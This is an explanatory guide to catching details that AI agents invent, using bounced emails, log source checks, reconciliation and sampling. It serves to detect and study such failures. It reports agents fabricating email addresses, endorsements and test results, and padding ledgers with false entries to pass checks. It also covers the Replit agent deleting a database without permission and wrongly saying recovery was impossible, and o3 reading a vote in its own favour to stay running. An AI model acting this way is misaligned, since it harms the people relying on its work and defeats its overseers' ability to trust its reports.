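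The agent could still write a false link without using the tool, but the customer would probably find out before paying. If the code has ten characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter, there are 62¹⁰, or about 840 thousand trillion, possible codes. Even with a million links live at once, an invented code would match one of them about once in 840 billion tries, compared with once in 97 for a random IBAN. In nearly every case the customer would see an error page and could report it, and no stranger would receive money.

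The agent still supplies the amount and the description, so it can still invent either one. A customer may notice a price that is too high, but has little reason to report one that is too low. The agent might also type a username in a chat message instead of sending a link. If the shop has told its customers that it takes orders only through links, they can tell that such a message is wrong even if they don't know the shop's real account.

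The argument for the links rests on their design. There is no published count of the payment details Claudius invented before and after the change. The shop's better results can't show what the links contributed, because Anthropic also introduced newer models, revised instructions and several other tools in the same phase.

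## Reading bounced and unanswered email

A failed email may produce a notice that only the agent sees. In autumn 2025, four Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails in roughly two weeks. Some were to charities about a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and others were to games journalists about a word puzzle the agents had built. According to Tekofsky, the agents invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails reached a person.

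### What the Village's records show

AI Digest, which runs the Village, publishes a timeline of each goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these summaries, which AI Digest warns may contain inaccuracies. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) dates the first charity emails to 28 October, after Reddit had blocked the agents from posting there. The agents contacted more than 50 organisations that day, and three emails bounced because the addresses were wrong. Several more emails bounced the next day, and the agents received a few automatic replies and a refusal from the charity Heifer International. They responded by sending follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines and writing to more than 20 other organisations.

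The agents paid closer attention to bounces in the puzzle campaign, which ran from 10 to 14 November. According to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, they found that 6 of the 29 emails Claude Opus 4.1 had sent to technology and gaming contacts had bounced, while none of Claude Haiku 4.5's 60 emails to healthcare organisations had. They paused to validate their contacts and drew up an "Email Reliability Matrix", in which they rated addresses beginning with "wellness@" or "tips@" above those beginning with "contact@" or "hello@".

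The bounces alerted the agents, but they read them as a delivery problem. Nothing in the timeline suggests that any agent asked where the addresses had come from. The matrix may even have encouraged the agents to invent more addresses, since a rule that "wellness@" works at healthcare organisations can be used to guess the next one.

There is no evidence that bounced emails alerted the people running the Village to the false claims. They had read the emails by 21 November, when Tekofsky's article appeared, but she doesn't explain what prompted them to look. In a case record, the agents' discovery of the bad addresses and the operators' discovery of the false claims need separate entries, with what prompted the second listed as unknown.

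The published counts also disagree. The two timelines add up to roughly 180 to 220 emails and nine counted bounces, plus the "several more" of 29 October, so the bounces are far from a majority. The agents may have missed some notices, or many of the invented addresses may have accepted mail that nobody read. Tekofsky's wording has also changed. In December, *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) quoted an earlier version, which said the agents sent about 300 emails and did not include the estimate of a few dozen. The current version says they attempted to send about 300. Settling the matter would require matching every address in the agents' sent mail to a source and every failure notice to an address.

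### How an email bounces

Mail servers deliver email using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, defined in RFC 5321 (2008). The sending server gives the recipient's address before it transmits the message, and the receiving server replies with a three-digit code. A code starting with 2 means the server accepts the recipient, 4 means a temporary failure, and 5 means a permanent one. The usual code for a mailbox that doesn't exist is 550. The sending server then stops trying to deliver the message and emails the sender a failure notice, often within seconds.

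Some receiving servers accept messages that they later fail to deliver. RFC 5321 makes those servers responsible for sending the bounce notice, which may arrive after the agent has recorded a success. Temporary failures take longer to report because the sending server should keep trying for at least four or five days. The Village's charity campaign ended on its fourth day, so some notices may have arrived after the agents had moved on.

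An agent can easily mistake a sent email for a delivered one. Willison reconstructed from the Village's logs how Claude Opus 4.5 confirmed each email in December 2025. It looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and checked that the count in the Sent folder had gone up by one, but both would happen even if the address were invented.

Failure notices usually include a more detailed status code, defined in the specification RFC 3463. RFC 3464 defines a format for the notices that software can read, with separate fields for the recipient and the status. The codes help distinguish a false address from the many other causes of failure.

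| Status code | Meaning | What it suggests about the address |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1 | No such mailbox at this domain | Mistyped, out of date or invented |
| 5.1.2 | The domain doesn't exist or can't take mail | Mistyped, out of date or invented |
| 4.2.2 or 5.2.2 | The mailbox is full | It exists |
| 5.7.1 | The server refuses the message under its own rules | Nothing either way |
| 4.4.1 | The receiving server isn't answering | Nothing yet |

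Mail services usually call any permanent failure a hard bounce. Cloudflare's email-sending service includes messages that the recipient's spam filters reject, so a hard bounce alone doesn't prove that an address is false. Servers also sometimes return a poorly chosen code, so the sentence that comes with it is worth reading.

The reasons emails bounce can be as informative as the number that bounce. RISC-V's *Real-time email delivery metrics across major providers* covers 24 hours of email from the mailing lists of RISC-V, a chip-design standard. At Google Mail, 95.9% of the delivery failures came from full mailboxes and 1.9% from addresses that didn't exist. People sign up to such lists with their own addresses. One day at one provider is a limited basis for comparison, but if nearly every failure in a batch comes from a nonexistent address, the addresses were plainly obtained in a different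 way.

Many invented addresses never bounce. An organisation can set up a "catch-all" domain that accepts mail for any name, and the message then lands in a shared mailbox or disappears. A server may also discard suspected spam without sending a notice. The invented address may even exist, and belong to the intended recipient or to a stranger. Haiku's 60 emails without a bounce are therefore weak evidence that its 60 addresses were real.

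### How a refusal became an endorsement

A bounce can expose a false address, but false claims in delivered messages trigger no notice. Haiku, the only agent with no bounces, told recipients that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the puzzle, although the site had about 25 visitors.

The claims about Heifer can be traced further because the original reply survives. Tekofsky reports that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each heard from a different Heifer representative, and that both representatives explicitly turned them down. Opus understood its reply correctly. Sonnet reasoned that a polite refusal meant Heifer had "read and reviewed" the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof".

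The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested its loading speed, though the agent o3 had run that test. Another email attributed the test to Heifer's Senior Director. Haiku announced that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 credited Heifer with seeing its potential for addiction recovery programmes. Opus, which had correctly understood the rejection it received, eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

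Opus's memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet's "social proof". An investigator who searched that memory for "Heifer" would have found apparent support for the endorsement, and could have confirmed whether it was real only by reading the email from Heifer.

Even the official timeline is unreliable on this point. Sonnet 4.5 wrote it and repeated its own original inference that Heifer had "at least reviewed the screener". Tekofsky, who read the reply, rejects that inference.

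Using models from several companies didn't prevent the spread. GPT-5 repeated the Heifer endorsement despite sending only seven emails, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven were accurate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) draws the same lesson from an earlier Village episode. In that episode, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents took a shared file as proof that the list was real. They lost more than eight hours each before a human intervened. No bounced email could have warned them, because there were no addresses to write to. The paper recommends periodically checking the facts an agent relies on against an outside source. For the endorsement, that would have meant rereading Heifer's two replies.

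### Using failure rates as an alarm

Suppose the furniture workshop's agent plans to email 200 interior designers about a new table. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

1. *Send a small batch and wait.* The agent writes to 40 designers, and the owner holds back the other 160 for a day. If all 200 went out within an hour, a stop rule would have nothing left to stop.

2. *Count address failures by campaign.* Ten of the 40 come back with code 5.1.1, a rate of 25%. In the same week, the workshop emailed 400 past customers, and four of those messages failed. Added together, that makes 14 failures in 440 emails, or 3.2%, which might not worry anyone. The usual bounce rate, which OneSignal, a messaging company, defines as permanent bounces divided by total sent, hides the problem if it covers the whole mailbox. Some services, including Cloudflare's, also put failed addresses on a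 list of recipients to avoid. Any message that a service withholds for this reason belongs in the count, or the rate may fall while the agent goes on using the same bad addresses.

3. *Compare with a list that people have verified.* The past customers typed in their own addresses when they ordered, and 1% of those failed. At that rate, the chance of three or more failures in a batch of 40 is about 0.75%. The owner could therefore stop the run at three address failures, provided that they also exceed 5% of the batch. Ten is well past both limits.

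4. *Inspect the messages that didn't bounce.* Thirty emails remain. The bookkeeper traces each address to its source and finds none for 12 of them. That makes 22 addresses without a source, of which the bounces exposed 10, fewer than half. The bookkeeper then checks the factual claims in the same 30 emails.

The inspection has to cover late messages as well as early ones. In the puzzle campaign, according to Tekofsky, most of the agents were accurate at first and became less so after about five to ten emails. Someone who read only the first three would have missed the fictional testimonials.

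Some email services for agents already stop sending when too many messages bounce. *Per-agent reputation graph*, a product page from the email service Mails.ai, describes automatic suspension when the bounce rate, checked every 15 minutes, exceeds 5%. AgentPost pauses an inbox with a high bounce rate and returns an error explaining why if the agent tries to send again. Both are vendors' descriptions of their own products, and AgentPost says the pause is meant to protect the sender's reputation with mail providers. A pause should also alert a person, since Willison points out that an agent with a browser could register a free webmail account elsewhere.

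A 5% bounce rule might not have halted the Village's charity campaign. Three bounces is nearly 6% of just over 50 emails, but exactly 5% of 60. A halt on 28 October would have come a day before the agents began making claims about Heifer. No bounce threshold would have stopped Haiku's 60 healthcare emails.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Most people don't answer unsolicited email, so a missing reply is only weak evidence that the address was invented. If 5% of real recipients would reply, an email to a real address goes unanswered 95% of the time, and one to a non-existent address 100% of the time. A missing reply is then only about 1.05 times as likely for an invented address as for a real one.

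A whole batch of unanswered emails can be stronger evidence than a single one, but only if the normal reply rate is known. At a 5% reply rate, 60 emails to real people would all go unanswered about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), and at a 1% rate, about 55% of the time. Nobody has published a normal reply rate for charities that receive emails from an AI agent. The Village's agents also gave recipients little time to answer. Some automatic replies promised an answer within five business days, but the agents sent urgent reminders after one.

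An automatic reply shows that an address works, but not that anyone has read the message. Clicks are also uncertain evidence, because security software often opens links to check them. The puzzle timeline reports that 29% of the healthcare emails led to a click, which would be about 17 of Haiku's 60. It also attributes 45–57% of the site's traffic to email, which would be 11 to 14 of the 25 visitors, from all the campaigns. The two figures may cover different days or count different things, but they don't support the agents' confidence in their healthcare outreach.

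Silence also doesn't mean that recipients believed what they read. In May 2026, *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) described a sharp increase in promotional emails that were clearly written by AI and called them "fundamentally dishonest". Sloan published this on his blog, so someone watching only the sender's inbox would not have seen it.

### What the operators did

Complaints quickly ended the agents' next large email campaign. Between 22 and 26 December 2025, with the goal of doing random acts of kindness, they sent hundreds of thank-you messages to developers and educators. Opus 4.5 had found the real address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in the public record of a code change, so the email reached him. Pike responded with a furious public post. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) records that the agents changed course after complaints from two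 other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied to Willison that the operators had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. He conceded that they should probably have done so roughly two months earlier, when the agents first wrote to organisations about poverty. Tekofsky's original article had treated the invented addresses as lucky because they protected the public from the emails. Willison objected that the real fault was letting agents write to strangers without human review. The invented addresses had also kept most of the emails from reaching people who might have complained, which may partly explain why the instruction came so late.

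The instruction did not end the practice entirely. In 2026, Haiku emailed well-known academics, including the philosopher David Chalmers, without approval and was ordered to stop, according to AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, a profile written by another Claude model. AI Digest doesn't explain how anyone found out about those emails.

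## Searching records and logs for details without a source

Searching an agent's own records can reveal invented details even when they haven't led to a complaint, failed payment or bounced email. Anyone with access to the log can search it on the agent's first day, before other people have relied on the work. The search can also expose guesses that happened to be right. It takes more effort than waiting for a complaint, and it needs a complete log.

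### The source check

The check starts from one piece of the agent's work, such as a payment, an email or a report.

1. *List the values.* Take every specific detail: names, amounts, dates, addresses, quotations.
2. *Search everything the agent had read up to then.* This includes its instructions, documents, tool results and memory. A document that arrived afterwards can't be the source, even if it contains the same number.
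3. *Follow each match back to the value's first appearance.* If the agent itself wrote the value there, the match doesn't count as a source.
4. *Try to compute what is missing.* The agent may have added two prices or turned "Thursday" into a date. Write the calculation down so that someone else can repeat it.
5. *Flag whatever is left, and look it up in an independent record.* The search shows that a value has no source. Only the independent record can show that it is false.

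In a made-up log from the furniture workshop, the owner asks the agent on Tuesday 5 May to book a courier for a customer, Ms Okafor.

| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 April, 14:10 | Tool result: Okafor's customer record, phone field empty |
| 2 | 28 April, 14:11 | Agent writes to memory: "Okafor, phone 07700 900142" |
| 3 | 5 May, 10:00 | Owner: "Book a courier for the Okafor order for Thursday. Insure it for the full price." |
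| 4 | 5 May, 10:01 | Tool result: order 318, table £950, bench £240, 12 Mill Lane, Leeds, weight blank |
| 5 | 5 May, 10:02 | Agent rereads its memory, including the phone number |
| 6 | 5 May, 10:03 | Tool call to the courier: 12 Mill Lane, Leeds; 7 May; insured for £1,190; 38 kg; phone 07700 900142 |

The booking in entry 6 contains five values. The address is in the order, the date follows from the owner's "Thursday", and £1,190 is the sum of £950 and £240. The bookkeeper flags the weight because it isn't in any earlier entry and nobody could work it out from the prices.

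The phone number is harder to check because a plain search finds it in two entries before the booking, 2 and 5, so a hurried checker would accept it. Entry 5 only repeats entry 2, which the agent wrote a minute after a lookup returned an empty field. The bookkeeper flags the number as invented on 28 April, a week before the booking.

The bookkeeper then weighs the table and bench together on the workshop's scales and gets 61 kg. To check the phone number, she emails Ms Okafor at the address Ms Okafor typed when she ordered, and asks for her number without showing the one on file. Ms Okafor gives a different number.

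### Where the search goes wrong

A search can miss a real source when the formats differ. An order may contain "1190.00" where a booking has "£1,190", so it helps to strip out spaces, commas and currency signs before searching. Some true values, such as the standard rate of VAT, have no source in the log because the model learned them in training. The check will flag these, and someone can clear them in a minute.

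A search can miss an invented number if the log contains the same number by chance. If the log contains 100 unrelated two-digit numbers, the chance that at least one of them is 38 is about two in three. With 100 unrelated eight-digit numbers, the chance that one matches a given account number is about one in 900,000. A reviewer who finds a short number in the log therefore also has to check what it refers to. The 38 has to be the weight of this order, not the number of chairs in another one.

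When an agent claims to have done something, a reviewer looks for the tool call that did it. In the AI Village, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had programmed a working controller for wheeled robots. According to Tekofsky, it had run no tests and had no robot to try the program on. Even a genuine tool call may not have had the claimed effect, so the reviewer also has to check the system itself. Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes reported finishing a task when the state of the system contradicted them. For instance, agents said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

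### What log readers found in the AI Village

Tekofsky's team read the Village's logs and looked for evidence that OpenAI's o3 was inventing details, as they suspected. Starting with a fresh memory, o3 had got stuck while trying to open a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. The team checked how often each agent invented such values and later mistook them for real ones. Tekofsky reports that o3 did this "a lot", without giving counts, and that none of the other agents had the habit.

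o3's placeholders were also unusually plausible. When asked for a personal website, it invented a person called Alex Doe as the subject. While Tekofsky was writing about the problem, o3 failed to find some data and created "synthetic" data in its memory instead.

The word "synthetic" was still in the record, where an investigator could find it. A daily search of an agent's memory for words such as "synthetic", "placeholder", "assumed" and "for now" takes little effort and can catch a made-up value before a later summary drops the label. The search will miss values that the agent never labelled.

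An agent's written reasoning also doesn't reliably contain a warning. When Sonnet 3.7 made up engagement figures for the puzzle game in its emails, the only related reasoning was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". A reader looking for signs of dishonesty might pass over that line because it reads like an ordinary to-do item. Checking where the figures came from would have shown that they had no source.

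Asking the same question would have exposed the vote result that o3 made up in its own favour. o3 never looked at the votes, so its log could not have contained a count. In an earlier vote among the agents themselves, one voted for o3 and one against, while Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained by accident because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay on by default. A source check would not have caught this self-serving interpretation, because the vote result was real.

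### A hacking that didn't happen

Agents can also misread their own records. In August 2026, three Village agents drafted a post claiming that someone had impersonated Claude Opus 4.5. An outside observer, floomf2653, went through the Village's public recordings and concluded in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* that Opus 4.5 had itself written the messages attributed to the impersonator.

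The dispute concerned a loan that another agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had taken out on the prediction site Manifold Markets in the site's currency, mana. On the afternoon of 6 August, a user asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.5 passed the request to the other agents and also to a second user. When Opus 4.6 refused, Opus 4.5 told two people but not the second user, so its conversation with that user ended with the request.

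At 9:42 the next morning, Opus 4.5 reread the conversation, did not remember writing its messages, and suspected a hack. The suspicion had some basis, because someone had broken into Opus 4.6's account the previous afternoon. By then the agents had also settled on an explanation for the requests for repayment. At 3:24 p.m. on 6 August, the agent GLM-5.2 had described them as a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed an instruction in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring all pressure about the loan. A message from Opus 4.5 supporting repayment no longer fitted what the agents had written down.

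The draft post also wrongly described dozens of 10-mana payments as gifts from people who wanted to restore the account after the break-in. Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message, and according to floomf2653, the senders were telling Opus 4.6 to repay the loan. Anyone looking only at the payments could have made the same mistake, but their purpose was clear from the accompanying messages.

This account is one person's reconstruction, and floomf2653 warns that the times are approximate. One passage puts GLM-5.2's monitoring on 5 August, a day earlier than the rest of the account. The recordings show Opus 4.5 sending the disputed messages, but how far GLM-5.2 influenced the decision not to repay is a matter of interpretation. The case record dates the invented detail to 7 August at 9:42. An outside reader discovered it by comparing a draft with the recordings, at an unknown time.

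### Reconciliation

Reconciliation means comparing two independently kept records of the same events to find entries that don't match. Accountants do it every month when they close a company's books. In *AI In Accounting*, Lee describes this as making sure the internal records match the bank statements, what customers owe and what the company owes its suppliers. The same method could expose fake user records, such as those a Replit coding agent created in 2025, because they would be missing from a separately kept list of sign-ups.

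Comparing individual entries can reveal an invented detail that comparing totals misses. Suppose the workshop's agent keeps the ledger for April and ends up with a balance of £9,480, while the bank statement shows £9,130. The agent adds an entry for "equipment repair, £350", and the two balances match. There was no repair. The agent had missed two card payments, £210 for varnish and £140 for saw blades. Comparing the entries shows three mismatches: a repair that isn't on the bank statement and two card payments that aren't in the ledger.

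AI models made this kind of false entry with real data in AccountingBench, a test that the New York research team Penrose Labs published in summer 2025. Penrose gave the models a year of financial records from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared their books with those of a certified public accountant. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Lee notes that some models couldn't close even one month.

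The models had to pass a reconciliation check as they worked, but many wrong balances passed it. According to Penrose, quoted in a Hacker News discussion preserved on frontpage, models could pass the check by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". One agent's log, also quoted there, includes the line "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Human bookkeepers also do this, and they call the resulting entry a plug.

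Members of the Penrose team answered questions in the same discussion. The check compared the balance in the ledger with the balance on the statement, and the model had to account for any difference, such as a payment that had not yet cleared. The team told the models not to game the check, which worked at first, but they eventually ignored the instruction. Forgetting within one long session can't be the whole explanation, because the team started each month with a fresh context and let the models look up their earlier decisions. Errors still carried over in the books. One month opened with a bank balance that differed from the statement by more than $100,000. The models tended either to do nothing about such gaps or to make a single pass without cleaning up.

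Comparing the models' books with the accountant's revealed errors that the check had missed. The models could not edit the accountant's books, and a filler entry could not make the two sets match. The logs then showed how the incorrect books had passed the check. A business that uses an agent instead of an accountant won't have a second set of books, but it can still match every entry to a line on the bank statement. An invented bank transaction would have no matching line.

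These results come from models that were current in mid-2025, and Penrose's chart shows the best of three runs for each. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a newer test, on which Claude Fable 5 had the top score, meeting 56.4% of the experts' grading criteria on a typical attempt. With eight attempts at each task, the best model fully solved only 21.5% of tasks at least once. Accounting was still difficult for much newer models, but these scores don't separate invented entries from ordinary mistakes.

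Matching ledger entries with the bank's records would not have caught the workshop's invented account number, because the ledger showed a payment of £2,380 to the timber yard on 6 March and the same amount left the bank that day. The yard's statement of account would have shown the invoice as unpaid, so the comparison has to include suppliers and customers as well as the bank.

### Agents that couldn't read the bills

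An agent may have the right document and still invent its contents. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared people and agents on 16 office tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task and ran four agent set-ups on all of them: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different models. This produced 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings. Test programs checked the results at several points in each task. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the humans', depending on the set-up, though the paper doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative differences.

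One task was to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which human workers found trivial. An agent that couldn't extract the figures made up plausible ones and delivered the spreadsheet, without mentioning in its reasoning that it had done so. The researchers had recordings of every action, so they could see that the agent had written the entries itself instead of taking them from the bills.

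A text search would work poorly in this case because the figures on a scanned bill aren't text. It would flag every value in the spreadsheet, including any the agent had read correctly, so someone has to open the images. Software that reads text from images could do a first pass, but it makes its own mistakes on poor scans.

In another task, a user supplied company annual reports as PDFs. The agent had trouble extracting the numbers, so it searched the web for the companies' reports and used those files instead. Its figures had a source, but not the one the user had provided, so a source check should record which document each value came from. The substitutes may have been just as good here because the reports were public, but if the user had supplied a company's private accounts, anything the agent found online would have been about something else.

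Wang and colleagues also found that the agent stopped inventing bills when they gave it a description of how a human worker had done the task. It viewed the bills one at a time, recorded the figures, then combined them into a correct spreadsheet.

### Having a model read the logs

The same study shows that automated summaries can hide invented details. To compare people with agents, Wang and colleagues had a model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, group the recorded actions into steps and describe the purpose of each. It described the step with the invented bills as "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", but the agent had made up five entries and exported them to a spreadsheet. The description repeated the task as the user had set it, so a manager who read only the summaries would have seen nothing unusual.

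The researchers then had the model check whether the actions in each step matched the description. On average, 95.6% of the agents' steps passed, compared with 92.8% of the humans'. The agents scored slightly higher even though their work was much worse, because the check did not test whether the data was real.

People also reviewed these automated verdicts, and their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.637. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The number of disagreements behind a given kappa depends on how often each reviewer rejects a step. If the model and the person each rejected 50 of 1,000 steps, a kappa of 0.637 would mean that they rejected about 33 of the same steps and disagreed on about 34 others, half rejected only by the model and half only by the person. Kappa was 0.781 for a second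 check, on whether neighbouring steps were distinct.

These figures show that a model can agree with people on nearly every step and still miss a third of the steps that matter. They are not error rates for finding invented details, since neither check involved looking for sources.

Andon Labs reviews its agents' work more loosely. Its team skims the logs and admits that it probably misses things. The founders told Latent Space that the agents talk to each other on Slack, so staff can follow much of what they do by reading the channels.

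The company used to ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether the logs from its simulated vending business contained anything worth tweeting about. Lukas Petersson, the other founder, recalled that the answer was usually no, or an enthusiastic yes about something dull. With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code reported lies and price-fixing, which alarmed the founders. In one case, a simulated customer asked for a refund on a faulty product. The vending agent promised the refund by email but never paid it, after weighing in its reasoning whether it could skip the payment.

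A program can find missing refunds by listing every refund the agent promised and looking for a matching payment. This doesn't require reading the agent's reasoning, so it also works for models whose reasoning outsiders can't read, which Petersson said was the case for Grok. A reviewer is generally less likely to make mistakes with a narrow question than with "Is anything interesting happening?" If a reviewing model has to name the log entry where each value first appeared, a program can check whether that entry exists and contains the value. The reviewer should work from the original log, since a summary may have left out the invented detail.

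Even a good reviewing model will raise many false alarms, because most runs (a run is one task from start to finish) contain no invented details. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs contain an invention, and that the model flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. It will flag 16 real cases and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms will be real. Someone still has to check all 65, but that is far less work than reading 1,000 runs. The four inventions the model missed are among the 935 runs it didn't flag, and a person will find them only by reading some of those too.

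The 80% in this example is an assumption, and anyone who relies on a reviewing model needs to measure its actual detection rate. One way is to copy some old logs, plant invented values in them and count how many the model finds. A small trial leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the model finds 16 of 20 planted values, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%.

### How many runs to read

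If a person can't read every run, the alternative is a random sample. When a proportion *p* of runs contain an invention, the chance of finding at least one by reading *n* runs is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of runs contain an invented detail, the chance that a sample of 50 runs includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 runs. The agent recordings in Wang and colleagues' study averaged 33.8 steps, so 149 runs of that length would mean reading about 5,000 steps.

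The formula holds only if the reader catches every invention. If the reader misses one in five, the chance of finding at least one in 50 runs falls to about 55%, and it takes 186 runs to reach 95%.

When a company reports that it reviewed 50 runs and found no invented details, the true rate could still be more than one run in 20. If 5.8% of all runs contained an invention, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about one time in 20. The review is even weaker evidence if the company chose the runs because they were short or recent.

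Choosing risky runs can save a lot of reading. Agents have a reason to invent details when they lack something, so the most promising runs are those where a lookup came back empty, a tool failed or a file was unreadable. A program can pick these out. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 runs are of this kind and that they include all 20 inventions. One in five of those runs then contains an invention, and reading 14 of them gives at least a 95% chance of finding one.

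Agents can invent details without a failed lookup to prompt them, as the Village's agents did with testimonials, so part of the sample should still be random. The sample should include both early and late work, as with the Village's emails, since AccountingBench's strongest models also did well at first.

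## Asking the agent and weighing what it admits

Asking an agent whether it made something up takes a minute, whereas reading logs can take days. But an agent's admission is weaker evidence than an employee's confession, because the agent generates it the same way it generated the invented detail and may have no better source for it. Press reports often quote these admissions as though an employee had confessed.

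### Nine days with Replit's coding agent

On 10 July 2025, Jason Lemkin began building an app with an agent from Replit, whose software lets people program by describing what they want. Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, and he doesn't write code. He posted about the work on X as he went. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) summarises the posts by date. Both it and TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* place day four on 13 July. Gizmodo adds the fake reports of that day.

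| July 2025 | What Lemkin reported | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The agent added made-up people to the database, wrote fake reports and overwrote data without asking | Apparently his own observation |
| 14 | It made up data again | Apparently his own observation |
| 16 | It had faked test results by writing fixed values into the code | The agent's admission, which the code could confirm |
| 18 | The live database was empty | His own observation |
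| 18 or soon after | The agent had "panicked" and run commands without permission | The agent's admission |
| 18 or soon after | Nobody could restore the data | The agent's claim, which was false |

According to SaaStr, the database had held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Press accounts disagree about whether the agent invented the fake users before or after the deletion. SFist (2025) describes the fabricated reports and user data as an attempt to cover up the deletion. But Rebholz and Gizmodo both report that the agent was inventing people by day four, five days before Lemkin found the database empty, so those people can't have been invented to hide the deletion. Audience Intelligence quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent kept "covering up bugs and issues" with fake data and fake reports. The agent may also have invented more after the deletion.

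The best-known figure in the case comes from a podcast, where Lemkin said that "no one in this database of 4,000 people existed". None of these accounts makes clear whether the 4,000 came before or after the deletion. The database that the agent emptied held 1,206 executives, so the 4,000 were either in a different database or in the same one at another time. They may have been an early batch of test users or come from a later attempt to refill the empty tables.

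### What rests only on the agent's word

Lemkin could see that the database was empty, but not why the agent had emptied it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent admitted to the unauthorised commands when questioned and wrote that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. SaaStr's own account gives the agent's explanation as the cause of the deletion.

The explanation is incomplete. If the queries were already coming back empty before the agent ran its commands, either they were run against the wrong place or the data was already gone. In the second case, something else had emptied the database, perhaps an earlier action by the same agent. A record of the commands would show which happened, but people have little reason to look for one after a dramatic admission.

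The agent also described its own intentions. After it misreported test results, Lemkin asked what was going on, and JikGuard's *Bad vibes* quotes the agent's answer: "This wasn't a hallucination or training-data leakage -- it was deliberate fabrication." Lemkin later said that the agent had lied on purpose. He may be right, but the agent's answer is almost no evidence of that. A log could show that the agent had read the true results and then reported different ones, but nothing suggests that the agent had consulted such a log or could otherwise tell a deliberate fabrication from an accidental one.

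Lemkin's wording also matters. "Why did you lie to me?" assumes that the agent lied, and a model that tends to agree with its user is likely to accept that assumption and build on it. The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't judge how much his wording shaped the admissions.

At least one of the agent's admissions was false. It told Lemkin that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that no rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was available. It also scored the damage at 95 out of 100. Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature, and SaaStr later recovered its data. The false admission was as contrite in tone as the agent's other statements.

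According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation on backups. It lacked a fact it needed about the system it was working in, so it made one up. The false statement about recovery was therefore also an invented detail, and potentially the most damaging of the nine days, because Lemkin's team nearly gave up on data that was still there.

### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes within 72 hours. Each app now has separate databases for development and live data, and by default the agent can work only on the development database. Users can restore an earlier state with one click. The agent must have access to Replit's documentation so that it can look up what is recoverable. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans with users but cannot change anything.

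These changes make deletion less likely and recovery easier, but none of them checks whether the people in a database exist. An agent restricted to a development database can fill it with fictional users just as easily. The documentation should help with questions about backups, but it can't show whether a test passed.

Replit's checkpoints now save the database and the agent's conversation along with the code. If Lemkin had had daily checkpoints like these, he could have compared them to find the day the 4,000 people first appeared, and read what the agent was doing at the time. That would have settled the disagreement between the press accounts without anyone asking the agent.

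### HurumoAI's user tests

In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, whose other founders and employees were all AI agents. He gave them email, phone lines and a chat system, and recorded the results for his podcast, *Shell Game*. StationLM's *The Startup Chronicles* (2025) has a transcript of the fourth episode, which opens with an unexpected call from Ash, the agent acting as chief technology officer.

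Ash reported that user testing of Sloth Surf, the app the company was developing, had finished on Friday with very good feedback. Ash also said that a colleague called Alex had improved performance by about 40% in one day, that the back end (the part of the app that runs on a server) was solid, and that marketing materials from Sarah, who didn't exist, needed review by Thursday. Ratliff answered that there had been no user testing, there was no back end, and Alex wasn't real.

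Ash apologised at once and said, "I don't actually have current information on Sloth Surf's real status." It blamed confusion about the purpose of the call and offered to find out the status. Later it sent Ratliff an unsolicited email about the damage to their working relationship.

Ash's most useful statement was that it had no current information, because that withdrew the whole report. Its apologies are less useful because Ratliff had already told Ash which parts were false, so Ash only had to agree. Ash volunteered no further corrections and didn't say whether the conversation it had mentioned with Megan, another agent, had taken place. A case record would list Ratliff's own knowledge of the company as the discovery route, since he objected before Ash admitted anything.

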